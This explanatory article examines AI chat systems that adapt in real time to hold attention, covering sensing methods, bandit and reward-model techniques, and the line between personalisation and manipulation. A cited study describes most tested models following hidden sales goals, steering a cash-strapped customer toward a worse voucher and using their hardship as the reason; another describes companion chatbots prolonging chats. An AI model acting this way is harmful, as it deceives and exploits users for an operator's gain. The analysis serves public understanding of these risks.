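# AI conversations that adapt in real time to hold attention: how they work and when personalisation becomes exploitation

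## What is a conversation that adapts to hold attention?

An AI conversation is adaptive when the system monitors how a person reacts and changes the subject, its tone or its arguments in response. Text chatbots can do this from the words a user types, and researchers have built systems that also read the user's face through a webcam. The adaptation may help the user understand something. It may also keep them talking longer than they meant to or steer them towards a purchase, and they may be unable to tell which is happening.

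In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, the augmented-reality engineer Louis Rosenberg (2025) imagines the commercial version as a sales pitch for a car. A man who is looking for a new car sits in a coffeehouse wearing AI-powered glasses, which can add computer-generated objects and people to what he sees. A sponsor has paid the company behind the glasses for the right to target him. The software waits until he glances away and then places a photorealistic couple at a nearby table. At first they make small talk. When he smiles slightly at a joke, or his pupils contract at a provocative remark, the software infers that he is listening, and the couple start to talk about how happy they are with the car they recently bought. His focus sharpens when they mention the engine, so they go on to talk about performance, but when his attention fades at the mention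 of the sound system, they drop the subject.

The man contributes to the conversation without speaking, through his facial expressions, posture, eye movements, breathing and blood pressure, and he may not know that he is taking part. Nobody tells him that the couple do not exist, that a sponsor has paid for them or that their conversation changes in response to his reactions. Rosenberg argues that without regulation, the platform would not have to tell him that the couple are there to promote something. Disclosure means telling a user that the speaker is an AI, who pays for it, what it senses or what it is trying to achieve.

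### Four steps and a thermostat

The mechanism at work in the coffeehouse is a feedback loop. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Influence: the system delivers a message meant to move one particular user.
2. Sense: it registers that user's reaction as it happens.
3. Adjust: it changes its tactics so that the next message persuades better.
4. Repeat: it goes through the same steps again, gradually increasing its influence.

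When the couple mention the engine, the glasses detect that the listener is paying closer attention, and the conversation moves to performance. This repeats with whatever the couple bring up next.

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with such loops, and its classic example is a thermostat. If a homeowner sets the dial to 20 degrees, that temperature is the target, or reference. The house is the system being controlled, and a thermometer is the sensor. The thermostat is the controller, which subtracts the measured temperature from the target and acts on the difference. In symbols, e = r − y, where r is the target, y the measurement and e the error. At 18 degrees the error is 2 and the heater runs until the house passes 20 degrees, when the error becomes negative. Controllers can be far more complicated; Rosenberg points to self-driving cars, which pursue their goals in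 traffic by similar methods.

In Rosenberg's comparison, a person takes the place of the house. The sensors are the cameras, microphones and eye-trackers in the glasses, and perhaps a heart-rate monitor, though how well such devices can measure attention is disputed. The controller is the generative AI that writes the couple's lines. The target is what he calls an influence objective, here getting the man to buy a particular car.

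The comparison with a thermostat fits less well in two places. A thermostat measures temperature, which is what the homeowner wants to change, but the glasses measure only signs of attention, not how close the man is to buying a car. The software has to assume that attention brings him nearer to a purchase, though he may find engines fascinating and have no intention of spending any money. A thermostat also normally works for the people who live in the house, whereas in the coffeehouse a sponsor the listener has never heard of sets the target.

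People can run this kind of loop without a machine. Rosenberg says that people usually call the four steps a conversation. In an article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, he compares them to the work of a salesperson, who talks with the customer, watches for hesitation and adjusts rather than presenting a fixed list of arguments. He thinks a machine would have unfair advantages over a human seller, including access to personal data about the customer. Still, if good salespeople and good friends both run the loop, its presence alone cannot show that anything is wrong with a conversation, and much depends on the goal.

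### Engagement as a goal, attention as a means

An attention signal is anything measurable during a conversation that a system treats as a sign of interest, such as reply length, gaze direction or a change in the voice. Engagement is a broader measure of how much and how long a person uses a system. Companies measure it in different ways. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from the chatbot company Chai Research, uses the average number of messages a user sends per session and retention, which is the share of users active on a given day, typically the thirtieth, after their first conversation. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, uses a model trained to predict whether a user will start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. Any of these measures can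 be high because users enjoy the conversation, or because they keep coming back after an unhelpful first answer.

A system has an engagement objective when its goal is to make such a figure as high as possible. Meta is unusually explicit about having one. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) define their goal as improving engagement for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They use reward models, which are trained to predict a score for a possible answer. One estimates the chance that the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, and the team used its estimates to help select training material for the next version of the chatbot. This loop is slower than the one in the coffeehouse, because the chatbot changes from one version to the next, over 15 versions, based on the reactions of many users, whereas the imaginary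 couple respond to one man from sentence to sentence.

Companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends, partners or confidants, are an everyday example of conversation that prolongs itself. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users report that their companions ended every turn with another question. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down. It encouraged him to describe his feelings, and he did, then said its words had made him feel better. The exchange could have stopped there, but the chatbot asked him to say more about how he felt now and told him it had all the time for him. When another user left for school, his companion asked him to give it a full account that evening. These reports show what the chatbots did but don't establish why, since a chatbot can learn to ask questions without anyone intending to keep users online.

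An influence objective is a goal that the operator or a sponsor sets for what the user should buy, believe or do. A car dealer, for example, might notice that a customer keeps returning to the boot and start talking about luggage space. The dealer needs the customer's attention only for as long as it helps the sale. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested chatbots with such a goal, instructing them to steer people who were choosing an e-book towards "sponsored" titles, which the researchers had picked at random.

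An engagement objective and an influence objective can look alike for the first few minutes, since a seller also has to get people to listen. They lead to different behaviour when holding attention conflicts with making the sale. Suppose the man in the coffeehouse laughs at the couple's jokes but stops listening whenever they mention the car. Software with an engagement objective would supply more jokes, while the sponsor's software would have to return to the car at some point, even at the risk of losing him. Or suppose he loves to hear about engines and the sponsor's car has a weak one. An engagement objective then favours more talk about engines, including those of rival makes, while an influence objective favours changing the subject. The difference is clearest at the end of the conversation, because a seller counts a short talk that leads to a sale as a success, whereas a system that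 maximises minutes would always have done better if the person had stayed.

Actual products may mix the two. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes an online shopping assistant whose developers measured success by the average number of rounds of conversation per session. In a trial with real customers, a version that gathered more information and pushed products less had longer conversations than the baseline. The developers attribute this to the assistant collecting context to make a better recommendation. That is plausible, and in that case the extra rounds served the shopper. But the number of rounds would also have risen if the questions had only slowed shoppers down, so the explanation can't be confirmed from that number alone.

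### The tutor who slows down

A tutor notices a pupil frowning, slows down and tries an easier example. The tutor has gone through the same four steps as the couple in the coffeehouse, but few people would object, because the pupil wants to understand the lesson and the tutor is adapting to help. This is responsive personalisation, which means adapting to a user to serve aims that the user has or would endorse.

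Schuchert and Holz (2026) at ETH Zürich built Aura, a machine counterpart of this tutor. A webcam films the user's face while a chatbot answers, and software estimates from the user's expressions whether they are engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. If signs of confusion persist, the chatbot switches mid-answer to simpler language or a concrete example. If the user seems bored, it condenses the material to its main points. Twenty people used the system in a laboratory to learn the difference between easily confused concepts. They spent an average of 73 seconds in conversation with Aura, compared with 93 seconds with GPT-4o and 100 with a Llama 3 model that did not adapt, and did about equally well on the test questions with all three. They rated their own progress in understanding highest with Aura, although only the advantage over Llama 3 was statistically significant.

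Aura's scoring rule rewards it when the user appears engaged and penalises confusion, frustration and boredom. In that narrow sense, Aura too works to hold attention. Yet sessions became shorter, because participants stopped talking to the chatbot once they felt ready for the questions. Holding someone's attention during an explanation is therefore different from maximising the time they spend.

Schuchert and Holz had told all participants about the sensing, but when asked, none said they had noticed the chatbot adapting in mid-answer. A user who benefits from the change may not mind. But users might be just as unlikely to notice if an advertiser used the same camera and switching mechanism to influence them.

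Rosenberg calls the danger the "AI Manipulation Problem" and comes close to treating the loop as manipulation in itself once it serves an influence objective. That would make every attentive salesperson a manipulator, so the term needs a narrower meaning. Manipulation is influence that works by getting round a person's reasoning, although scholars dispute the exact definition. Talking about engines to a man who cares about engines need not do that, since it may give him information he would have asked for. Praise from the invented couple does get round his reasoning, because he will wrongly weigh it as the experience of two ordinary owners with nothing to gain.

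Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of a person's weakness or situation for someone else's gain. In his 2023 paper, Rosenberg describes systems that would learn whether a user responds best to facts, emotional appeals or pressure on their insecurities. If such a system learned that a user worries about looking poor, and kept returning to that worry to sell them a car, this might be exploitation even if everything it said about the car were true.

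### How much of this exists

The coffeehouse is a thought experiment. Rosenberg considers such a loop feasible but reports no system that has run one. In a VentureBeat guest post, *What if the real risk of AI isn't deepfakes but daily whispers*, he describes adaptive influence through smart glasses and earbuds as coming soon. Some of the components exist separately. Aura adapts a chatbot's wording to the user's face, but it is designed for tutoring and has no sponsor. The chatbots in the e-book experiment pursued a sponsor's goal through text.

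A simple version of the loop can work through text alone, because the system can judge the user's interest from their replies. In a chat window, the car pitch might begin with a question about what matters in a car. If the user writes three lines about acceleration but answers a question about loudspeakers with a single word, the next message is about the engine. This version needs no camera or simulated couple, but it gives the system much less information than Rosenberg imagines. Users also know they are in a conversation, though they may not know its purpose.

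Rosenberg writes as an inventor as well as a critic. He is chief executive and chief scientist of Unanimous AI, according to the company's profile page, *Louis Rosenberg, PhD*, and he filed a provisional patent application on conversational advertising in June 2005. *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising* (Rosenberg, 2006), the full application filed in March 2006, proposes an automated agent that talks to people about products and gives them credits, which they can exchange for films, music or television programmes. The more actively they take part, the more they earn. The agent can judge participation by the length of the conversation, the number of words and questions from the user, and well-timed smiles, nods and eye movements.

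The application uses a car as its running example too. A user in Florida hears about the air conditioning, and a user in Canada hears about handling in snow. The application also covers software that works out which appearance, accent or style of conversation keeps a particular user talking longer, and then uses it more often with that user. So Rosenberg had described much of the mechanism as a product about seventeen years before he presented it as a threat. His experience makes his account of how such a system would operate more credible, but it cannot show how persuasive the system would be, and his papers on the manipulation problem contain no experiments on that. The 2006 design was also more open than the coffeehouse pitch, because users would agree to take part in an advertisement and could watch their credits add up as they talked.

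## What can a system measure about a user's attention?

Software like the agent in Rosenberg's patent application can count a user's words, smiles and nods. It has to infer from these counts whether the user is interested, and that inference can be wrong even when the counts are exact. A chat system already receives the user's typed text, but recording brain activity requires the user to wear electrodes.

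### What people type

A chatbot already receives the user's text, so it can count the words in each reply, time the pause before it, note follow-up questions and recognise a goodbye. It might infer interest from a long, quick reply and boredom from a short, slow one. In the car pitch, a three-line reply about acceleration would suggest that the user is interested in the engine.

Those three lines might also be a complaint. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined 109 real chatbot conversations and checked whether each user message after the first contained feedback on the previous answer. Later in the conversations, more than half of the messages did, and most of that feedback was negative. Users rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake, corrected it or asked for something missing. A request to label the y-axis of a chart, for example, prolongs the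 conversation only because the chatbot left the label out. Praise can mislead as well, since some users praised the chatbot to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks.

Software could try to separate complaints from interest. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to spot messages containing feedback. It found only 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Current models may well do better, but even the researchers did not always agree with each other. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

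Pauses are harder still to interpret, because a user who takes two minutes to reply may be thinking, typing on a phone or answering the door. A goodbye is much clearer, but it shows only that the user wants to stop talking, not why. The man may be leaving to book a test drive, for example. A goodbye is also when intervening would most help a system meet an engagement objective.

### How they sound

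A microphone picks up pitch, loudness and tone of voice, which software uses to estimate how involved the speaker is. MultiMediate, an annual research competition, tests such estimates on recorded conversations. *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for November 2026. As a baseline, the organisers trained the same simple model on one type of signal at a time. On recordings of adults, a set of 88 voice measurements did best, with an average score of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the best video signal and 0.23 for the words themselves. A score of 1 would mean that the estimates matched human ratings exactly, and 0 would mean no agreement.

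The competing teams used more elaborate models, and the best of them averaged 0.74. On conversations in English, French and German between an expert and a novice, the top score rose only from 0.79 to 0.82 in a year, and Funk and colleagues think progress is levelling off. The methods scored almost as high, 0.80, in Indonesian, Spanish, Italian and Arabic. They reached only 0.66 on recordings made in Japan, even though the teams could train on examples from the same collection. The best average for children at play was 0.52 on a comparable scale. Even a model with a perfect score would only reproduce raters' judgements of how engaged a person seems.

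Voice analysis can fail when people say little or when there is background noise. Most of the children who played with a robot said little, and in those sessions the 88 voice measurements did no better than chance. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (Rüppel, Rudenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a talking robot was demonstrated at a convention, background noise sometimes caused the system to transcribe words nobody had spoken. Noise in a coffeehouse would cause the same problem.

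### Where they look

A webcam films the eyes, and software estimates which part of the screen the user is looking at. *EasyEyes*, a paper on software for online vision experiments, gives the error of WebGazer, a free webcam eye-tracker, as about 4 degrees. A better camera reduces this to 1.5 degrees, and a laboratory eye-tracker achieves 0.5. On a screen 60 centimetres away, 4 degrees is about 4 centimetres. With that error, software can tell whether someone is looking at a picture of an engine or a picture of a dashboard if the two are well apart, but not which word they are reading. Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026), in *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, report that performance also depends on the device and the set-up.

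Webcams are also slow. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* describes a comparison in which the webcam tracker WebGazer took about 14 measurements a second and laboratory equipment took about 430. The webcam picked up the same broad differences between groups of people, but half a second or more later. In another experiment, webcam gaze during online reading predicted when people's minds wandered and when they misunderstood the text. Coarse gaze data can therefore be informative about attention, but a half-second delay makes it harder to match a glance to the phrase that prompted it.

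Two experiments with robots went further and passed gaze data to a language model. In *Evaluating Efficiency and Engagement in Scripted and LLM-Enhanced Human-Robot Interactions* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2025), 15 people loaded a box onto a robotic forklift, following instructions from a small humanoid robot mounted on it. Each participant wore eye-tracking glasses and worked with two versions of the robot. One followed a script. In the other, GPT-4o-mini received a list of the objects in view and the ones the participant had looked at, and chose what the robot said. Participants' eye movements differed between the two versions, but their ratings of trust and likeability did not differ significantly. The median likeability score was 20 out of 25 for both.

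Rüppel and colleagues then made the task ambiguous by having the robot point towards some boxes without saying which one it meant. They analysed the 21 of 29 participants who asked the robot at least one question. They found no significant difference between the scripted and the gaze-informed robot in how long people's eyes rested on things, how their eyes jumped from place to place or how hard they appeared to be thinking. But participants felt more confident about the task with the gaze-informed robot, at 5.6 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed small effects. Neither study can isolate the value of gaze, because the gaze-informed robot also had a language model and the scripted one did not.

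### What their faces show

The same webcam can film facial expressions. Aura, the adaptive tutor from the previous section, interprets them in two stages. Its software first estimates how far a face shows happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust, anger or no emotion. It then infers engagement, confusion, frustration and boredom from those estimates rather than measuring them directly, using weights derived from labelled videos of people learning online.

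Psychologists disagree about whether facial expressions are good enough evidence even for a guess about emotion. Paul Ekman argued in 1992 that there is a small set of basic emotions, and researchers who follow him look for an expression typical of each. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged this approach in a 2019 review, arguing that facial movements are imperfect signals that vary with culture and situation. The man in the coffeehouse might frown because he disagrees, is concentrating or has the sun in his eyes.

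Schuchert and Holz largely accept the criticism. They treat expressions as noisy evidence and warn that Aura may misread people whose expressions differ from those in the training data, including people with facial paralysis. European law restricts some uses of emotion recognition, partly for reasons like these.

Aura's results do not show that its readings were accurate. The study did not include a comparison chatbot that simplified or shortened its answers at random moments, so some of the time saved could have come from plainer, shorter writing rather than from the camera's readings.

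### Pupils and pulse

An eye-tracker can also measure pupil width, and a watch can measure heart rate. Both change with excitement and mental effort, so a system might use them to infer interest. But pupils also shrink when someone looks from a dark corner to a bright window, and heart rate rises after coffee or a flight of stairs.

In the forklift experiment, Schreiter and colleagues found that people's pupils averaged 3.57 millimetres wide whichever version of the robot gave instructions, even though their eyes moved differently. Park, Mansour and colleagues (2026) regard pupil size, heart-rate variability and skin conductance as only indirect evidence of satisfaction in *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs*. For example, a user's heart could race because they are delighted by the engine or alarmed by the price.

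### Electrical activity in the brain

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records tiny voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Software separates the recording into bands by frequency, measured in cycles per second, or hertz. Researchers associate the beta band (13–30 Hz) with sustained attention, alpha (8–12 Hz) with relaxation and theta (4–8 Hz) with fatigue. A common engagement index divides the strength of the first by the sum of the other two:

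engagement index = beta / (alpha + theta)

In *NeuroChat*, Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) built a tutor around this index. A headband recorded EEG, the system calculated the index once a second, and a language model received the score with each request. In a study with 24 people, both the index and participants' own reports showed higher engagement than with a chatbot that did not adapt, but participants did not learn significantly more in the short term.

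*An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (Khurana and Liew, June 2026) found no such difference in the brain data. Khurana and Liew, both at a Texas high school, recorded 48 pupils aged 14 to 18 with a consumer headband. The pupils used ChatGPT as a tutor that gave hints, as a collaborator or as a solver that supplied the answer. The engagement index did not differ significantly between these uses, or between working with and without AI, but the pupils paused to think most often with the tutor and least often with the solver. They also showed the most signs of stress with the tutor. Khurana and Liew caution that a headband with two active electrodes on the forehead could have missed subtler effects. They also added the gamma band, which lies above beta, to the numerator of the formula, so their engagement index is not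 the same quantity as NeuroChat's.

Other researchers want to detect several kinds of attention. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (Zhang, November 2025) proposes combining EEG with eye-tracking to classify each five-second stretch as high attention, stable attention, dropping attention, overload or distraction. A language model would then adapt its answers to the detected state. Ten students would supply the training data and twenty would test the system. The proposal contains no results. Zhang hopes for at least 70% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing among five states. One earlier EEG system that Zhang cites distinguished three levels of attention with 57% accuracy.

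The training plan is also weak because it gives each state its own task. Students read a technical passage for high attention, copy the same sentence repeatedly for dropping attention, and do timed sums while memorising words for overload. A classifier could score well by telling arithmetic from typing, without detecting attention. Zhang would ask students every 30 to 60 seconds how focused they were and have two experts check the labels, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

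Workload is harder to measure in actual conversation than in such tasks, as Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, a study of four men wearing caps of 64 electrodes. For two of them, the researchers trained software to tell mental arithmetic from rest, with 68% and 81% accuracy. These two then took part in a spelling contest run by a voice chatbot, with words ranging from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism". The estimated workload rose steadily for one man. For the other, it rose and then fell towards the end, with no statistically significant overall trend. He may have given up when the words became too hard.

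The other two men watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target, and the software learned to tell good moves from bad ones with 67% and 64% accuracy. The researchers called this signal "agreement" and looked for it again while a chatbot completed sentences with expected or unexpected words. The signal fluctuated throughout but showed no clear response to those words, and the researchers did not run a statistical test. Judging that a cursor has moved the right way may be a different mental event from accepting what someone says.

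Park and colleagues report a higher figure, 81% accuracy, for software that distinguished "very satisfied" from "very dissatisfied" readers. They recorded 30 people reading answers written by language models, but left out all the milder ratings, which made up nearly half of the roughly 1,500 trials. The same people also appeared in both the training and the test data, so the result does not show that the method would work on someone new. They present it as a demonstration of feasibility, not as an estimate of real-world accuracy.

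### Why attention is not approval

People pay attention to things they dislike, distrust or fail to understand. Baradari and colleagues cite an experiment in which the medical students who struggled most with a reasoning task had the highest EEG engagement, probably because they were working hardest. In *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention*, the look of what people were shown affected their opinions more than their gaze, at least as measured by webcam. In the forklift study, by contrast, eye movements differed but there was no significant difference in liking.

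Engagement also does not guarantee results such as learning. The EEG classifier in *Preference vs. Performance* (2026) identified with over 83% accuracy whether learners were being taught in a format they preferred. The preferred format changed their measured engagement but not how much they learned.

A sale requires more than attention. The man in the coffeehouse might listen closely but not believe the couple's claims, or believe them but be unable to afford the car. The robot and EEG experiments didn't measure purchases, so their results can't be used to estimate how likely someone is to buy based on how long they pay attention. A seller would have to work that out from sales records.

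### What a 70% sensor is worth

Even attention is easy to overestimate. Suppose a sensor is right 70% of the time, whether or not the user is interested, and one topic in five truly interests him. If the couple raise 100 topics, 20 interest him, and the sensor correctly registers interest in 14 of those. It also wrongly registers interest in 24 of the other 80. Of the 38 readings of "interested", only 14 are correct:

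0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) ≈ 37%

The false alarms outnumber the correct readings because far more topics bore him than interest him. The sensor is better at ruling topics out, as about 90% of its "not interested" readings are correct. But software with no sensor could be right 80% of the time by assuming that every topic bores him.

Repeated readings help if their errors are independent. Before any reading, the odds that a topic interests the user are 1 to 4. Each reading of "interested" multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

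| "Interested" readings in a row | Chance that he is interested | Share of truly interesting topics that produce such a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 70% |
| 2 | 58% | 49% |
| 3 | 76% | 34% |
| 4 | 88% | 24% |

A system can be more certain if it waits for three such readings in a row, but it will then miss about two thirds of the topics he cares about. It also has to stay on a topic long enough to collect the readings, which may bore him.

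The gain disappears when every error has the same cause. If the sun makes the man squint and the software mistakes this for concentration, the next reading will probably be wrong too. In the extreme case, each reading repeats the last, and the chance is still 37% after a thousand readings. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second therefore does not supply 30 independent pieces of evidence. Averaging removes the effect of a blink, but it does not correct the error when the software always misreads someone's face.

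Comparing users with their own resting state can correct some persistent errors, so Khurana and Liew recorded a minute of rest. Combining signals that fail for different reasons also helps. For example, sunlight may distort a sensor reading, but it doesn't affect the length of a typed reply. Often the simplest remedy is to ask the user what matters to him in a car. If his answer narrows the list so that half the remaining topics interest him, a single positive reading from the same sensor is correct 70% of the time.

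### What ordinary products can use now

Any chatbot can already use text and timing without extra equipment. Voice products can also analyse the user's voice, though less reliably in noisy places or when several people speak. Webcam gaze tracking and facial analysis are technically feasible. WebGazer needs only an ordinary webcam, and Aura used a consumer camera with a powerful graphics card for processing. Such tools can roughly estimate whether someone is looking at the screen or which large object they are looking at, but the evidence does not support relying on them to decide that a particular person is bored or convinced.

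A watch can measure heart rate in everyday life, but none of these studies connects a change in pulse to interest in a particular topic. Measuring interest from pupil size requires good eye-tracking and steady light, so it is largely confined to the laboratory. EEG headbands are on sale, and NeuroChat shows that a headband can send data to a chatbot in real time, but they are sensitive to movement. For now, a car seller would learn more from what a customer types than from EEG. The attempts to detect agreement or satisfaction used caps with 64 electrodes, and *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (Gherman and Zander, 2025) used the same number, with gel under each, to study people's reactions to written text.

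## How does the system decide what to say next?

Once a system has estimated a listener's attention, developers have four main ways to choose its next words. They can give a language model an instruction and let it adapt as the conversation goes on, or add a bandit algorithm, which tries a few options and returns to the ones that work. They can also have a reward model pick the best of several draft replies, or use reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. A product may combine several of these methods.

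### An instruction and the conversation so far

Before each reply, a language model receives the system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that users normally don't see, followed by the conversation so far. For the car pitch, the operator might tell the model to interest the customer in the car, say more about any topic he responds to and drop any that bores him. When he types three lines about acceleration, the model receives them along with those instructions and will probably write about the engine next. An operator with a camera could attach an attention score to each message, much as the makers of NeuroChat did with their EEG index.

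This method needs a capable model and an instruction, but no training data. The model does not change, and it retains nothing when the conversation ends. A product can keep information between conversations by saving notes, for example that the customer likes fast cars and has two children, and adding them to the next prompt. *PaRT* (2025) describes a social chatbot that uses a profile of the user, together with live search results, to start conversations and change topics. In a seven-day trial, conversations with it lasted 362 seconds on average, compared with 297 for chatbots that left the user to lead. The trial can't show how much of the difference came from the profile, because the chatbot also raised topics unprompted.

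A model may pick up information about the listener that nobody asked it to look for. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained simple classifiers on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The classifiers could estimate the listener's personality and find the point in a conversation where persuasion succeeded or failed. This shows that the activations contain that information, but not that the model uses it when it writes a reply.

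One sentence in the system prompt can turn this kind of adaptation against the customer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 invented scenarios. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without a sales goal, then told it to get the customer to take the other. In one scenario, an airline passenger who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the passenger's lack of money as the reason.

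Fourteen of the 15 models followed the hidden goal. The nine open-source models steered customers towards the sponsored option in 54% of replies, compared with 14% when they had no goal. The figure rose to 69% when the models were promised points for success and asked to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, promoting the option in at most about 2% of replies, whatever the instruction.

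To find out whether the models targeted vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues compared replies to customer messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They counted how often a reply used that sentence as a reason to accept the offer or to pressure the customer into accepting it. In the open-source models, the sales goal raised this rate by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money trouble than for those without, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. The goal raised the rate less, however, for customers who said they didn't understand such products than for those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. Each test covered a single reply to a scripted message, so the results don't show how a model would adjust over a long conversation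 or whether a real customer would give in.

### Trial and error over a few topics

Unlike a prompted model, a bandit algorithm keeps a tally of what has worked. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and any coin spent testing another machine can't be spent on the one that looks best so far. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of online advertising, where each banner advertisement is a machine and a click or a sale is a payout.

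In the car pitch, the machines are topics, and a mention succeeds if it holds the listener's attention. The algorithm keeps a count of successes and failures for each topic and estimates the chance that the next mention will succeed:

estimate = successes / (successes + failures)

Each topic starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives an estimate of 0.5 and stops the algorithm from treating a single mention as conclusive. Suppose that performance then holds the man's attention in four of five mentions, safety in one of two and running costs in one of three. Including the starting counts, performance has five successes in seven, an estimate of 0.71. Safety has two in four, or 0.50, and running costs two in five, or 0.40. An algorithm designed to hold attention therefore selects performance as the next topic.

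Suppose the man has said what matters to him in a car, and the developer turns his answer into weights of 0.1 for performance, 0.6 for safety and 0.3 for running costs. The algorithm multiplies each estimate by its weight.

| Topic | Mentions that held attention | Estimate | Weight from the buyer | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 4 of 5 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Safety | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
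| Running costs | 1 of 3 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

Safety now comes out well ahead. Both calculations use the same reactions from the man and the same estimates, and differ only in the objective. Russo and colleagues also separate outcomes from objectives in their notation, with one symbol for the outcome the algorithm observes and another for the function that turns it into a reward. The operator chooses that function. A sponsor could replace the buyer's weights with its own profit margins, and the algorithm would then optimise for an influence objective using the same data.

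Even with the buyer's weights, the calculation can lead the system to drop safety, the topic he cares about most. If the system had mentioned safety eight times without ever holding his attention, safety's estimate would be 1/10 and its score 0.06, so the system would switch to running costs. A good salesperson might instead look for a clearer way to explain the crash tests.

An algorithm that always picks the topic with the highest score can also miss a better one. If the couple mention the engine first and the man listens, the estimate for performance rises to 0.67 while the untried topics stay at 0.5. So the next mention is about the engine again, and the algorithm may never try a topic he would have listened to more closely. Russo and colleagues simulated such an algorithm with three options that succeeded 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and in some runs it settled on an inferior one.

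Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for assigning patients in clinical trials, avoids this. For each topic, the algorithm draws a random success rate from the range the counts make plausible, then picks the topic with the highest draw. A topic with few mentions has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again. With the unweighted counts in the car example, the next topic would be performance about seven times in ten, safety about two and running costs about one. A sudden change of subject could therefore be the algorithm testing a topic on the listener.

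The basic version assumes that success rates stay fixed, but people tire of hearing about engines. It also treats every reading as correct, so a sensor error gets counted as a success or a failure. Ten mentions are also very little data. To learn faster, an operator could pool the counts from many customers. A new customer would then at first hear about whatever had interested the others. The algorithm needs only a short list of options, a signal of success, and two stored numbers per topic. If the operator saves these numbers under the customer's account, the next conversation can start where the last one stopped.

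A bandit can pick a topic but can't write a sentence about it, so a developer might pair it with a language model, though this does not always help. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) reports a field study of daily messages that encouraged people to exercise. Participants found messages written with a language model more helpful than messages built from templates, but using a bandit to choose the motivational technique did not raise their ratings further. The study measured perceived helpfulness, so a bandit might still improve a system's ability to hold attention or sell. Combining the two can also slow a system down, according to *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), and a live conversation leaves little time for extra computation.

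### The best of four drafts

A system can write several complete replies and choose among them, instead of choosing a topic first. Suppose the man asks about fuel consumption. One draft only answers the question, while another also asks what he drives now. A reward model trained to predict whether a user will reply would probably score the second draft higher, and he would see only that one.

Irvine and colleagues tested this method on Chai's chatbot app in 2023. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model that they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. For each message, GPT-J wrote four replies and a much smaller reward model picked one.

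The team labelled 50 million partial conversations from the app using what users had done, rather than paying people to judge which replies were engaging. A reply counted as engaging if the user answered it, or if the user did not press the button that requests a different reply. In another version, the label came from users' star ratings. The first label, whether the user answered, is flawed because every conversation ends, so each one contains at least one "failure", even when the user enjoyed the chat and left only to catch a bus.

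The researchers then ran A/B tests, in which an app assigns users at random to different versions. According to their summary, tests on groups of 10,000 new users showed conversations up to 70% longer and retention up by more than 30%. The 70% figure is hard to trace. The largest increase in the text of the results is 54%, and part of it comes from switching to a different underlying chatbot. The average also leaves out conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have made it unstable. On one day in October 2022, about one conversation in a thousand had more than 5,000 messages. The test therefore provides little evidence about the people who used the app most.

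A 30-day comparison of three reward models is more informative. All changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not request a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. Someone who keeps answering may be correcting the chatbot or waiting for the story to improve. "Engagement" can therefore mean longer conversations or more return visits, and a company's chatbot will differ somewhat depending on which it chooses.

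Raising the number of drafts from four to 16 lengthened conversations by about 14%. But 16 drafts cost four times as much to produce, and delay drives users away. When the team deliberately added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

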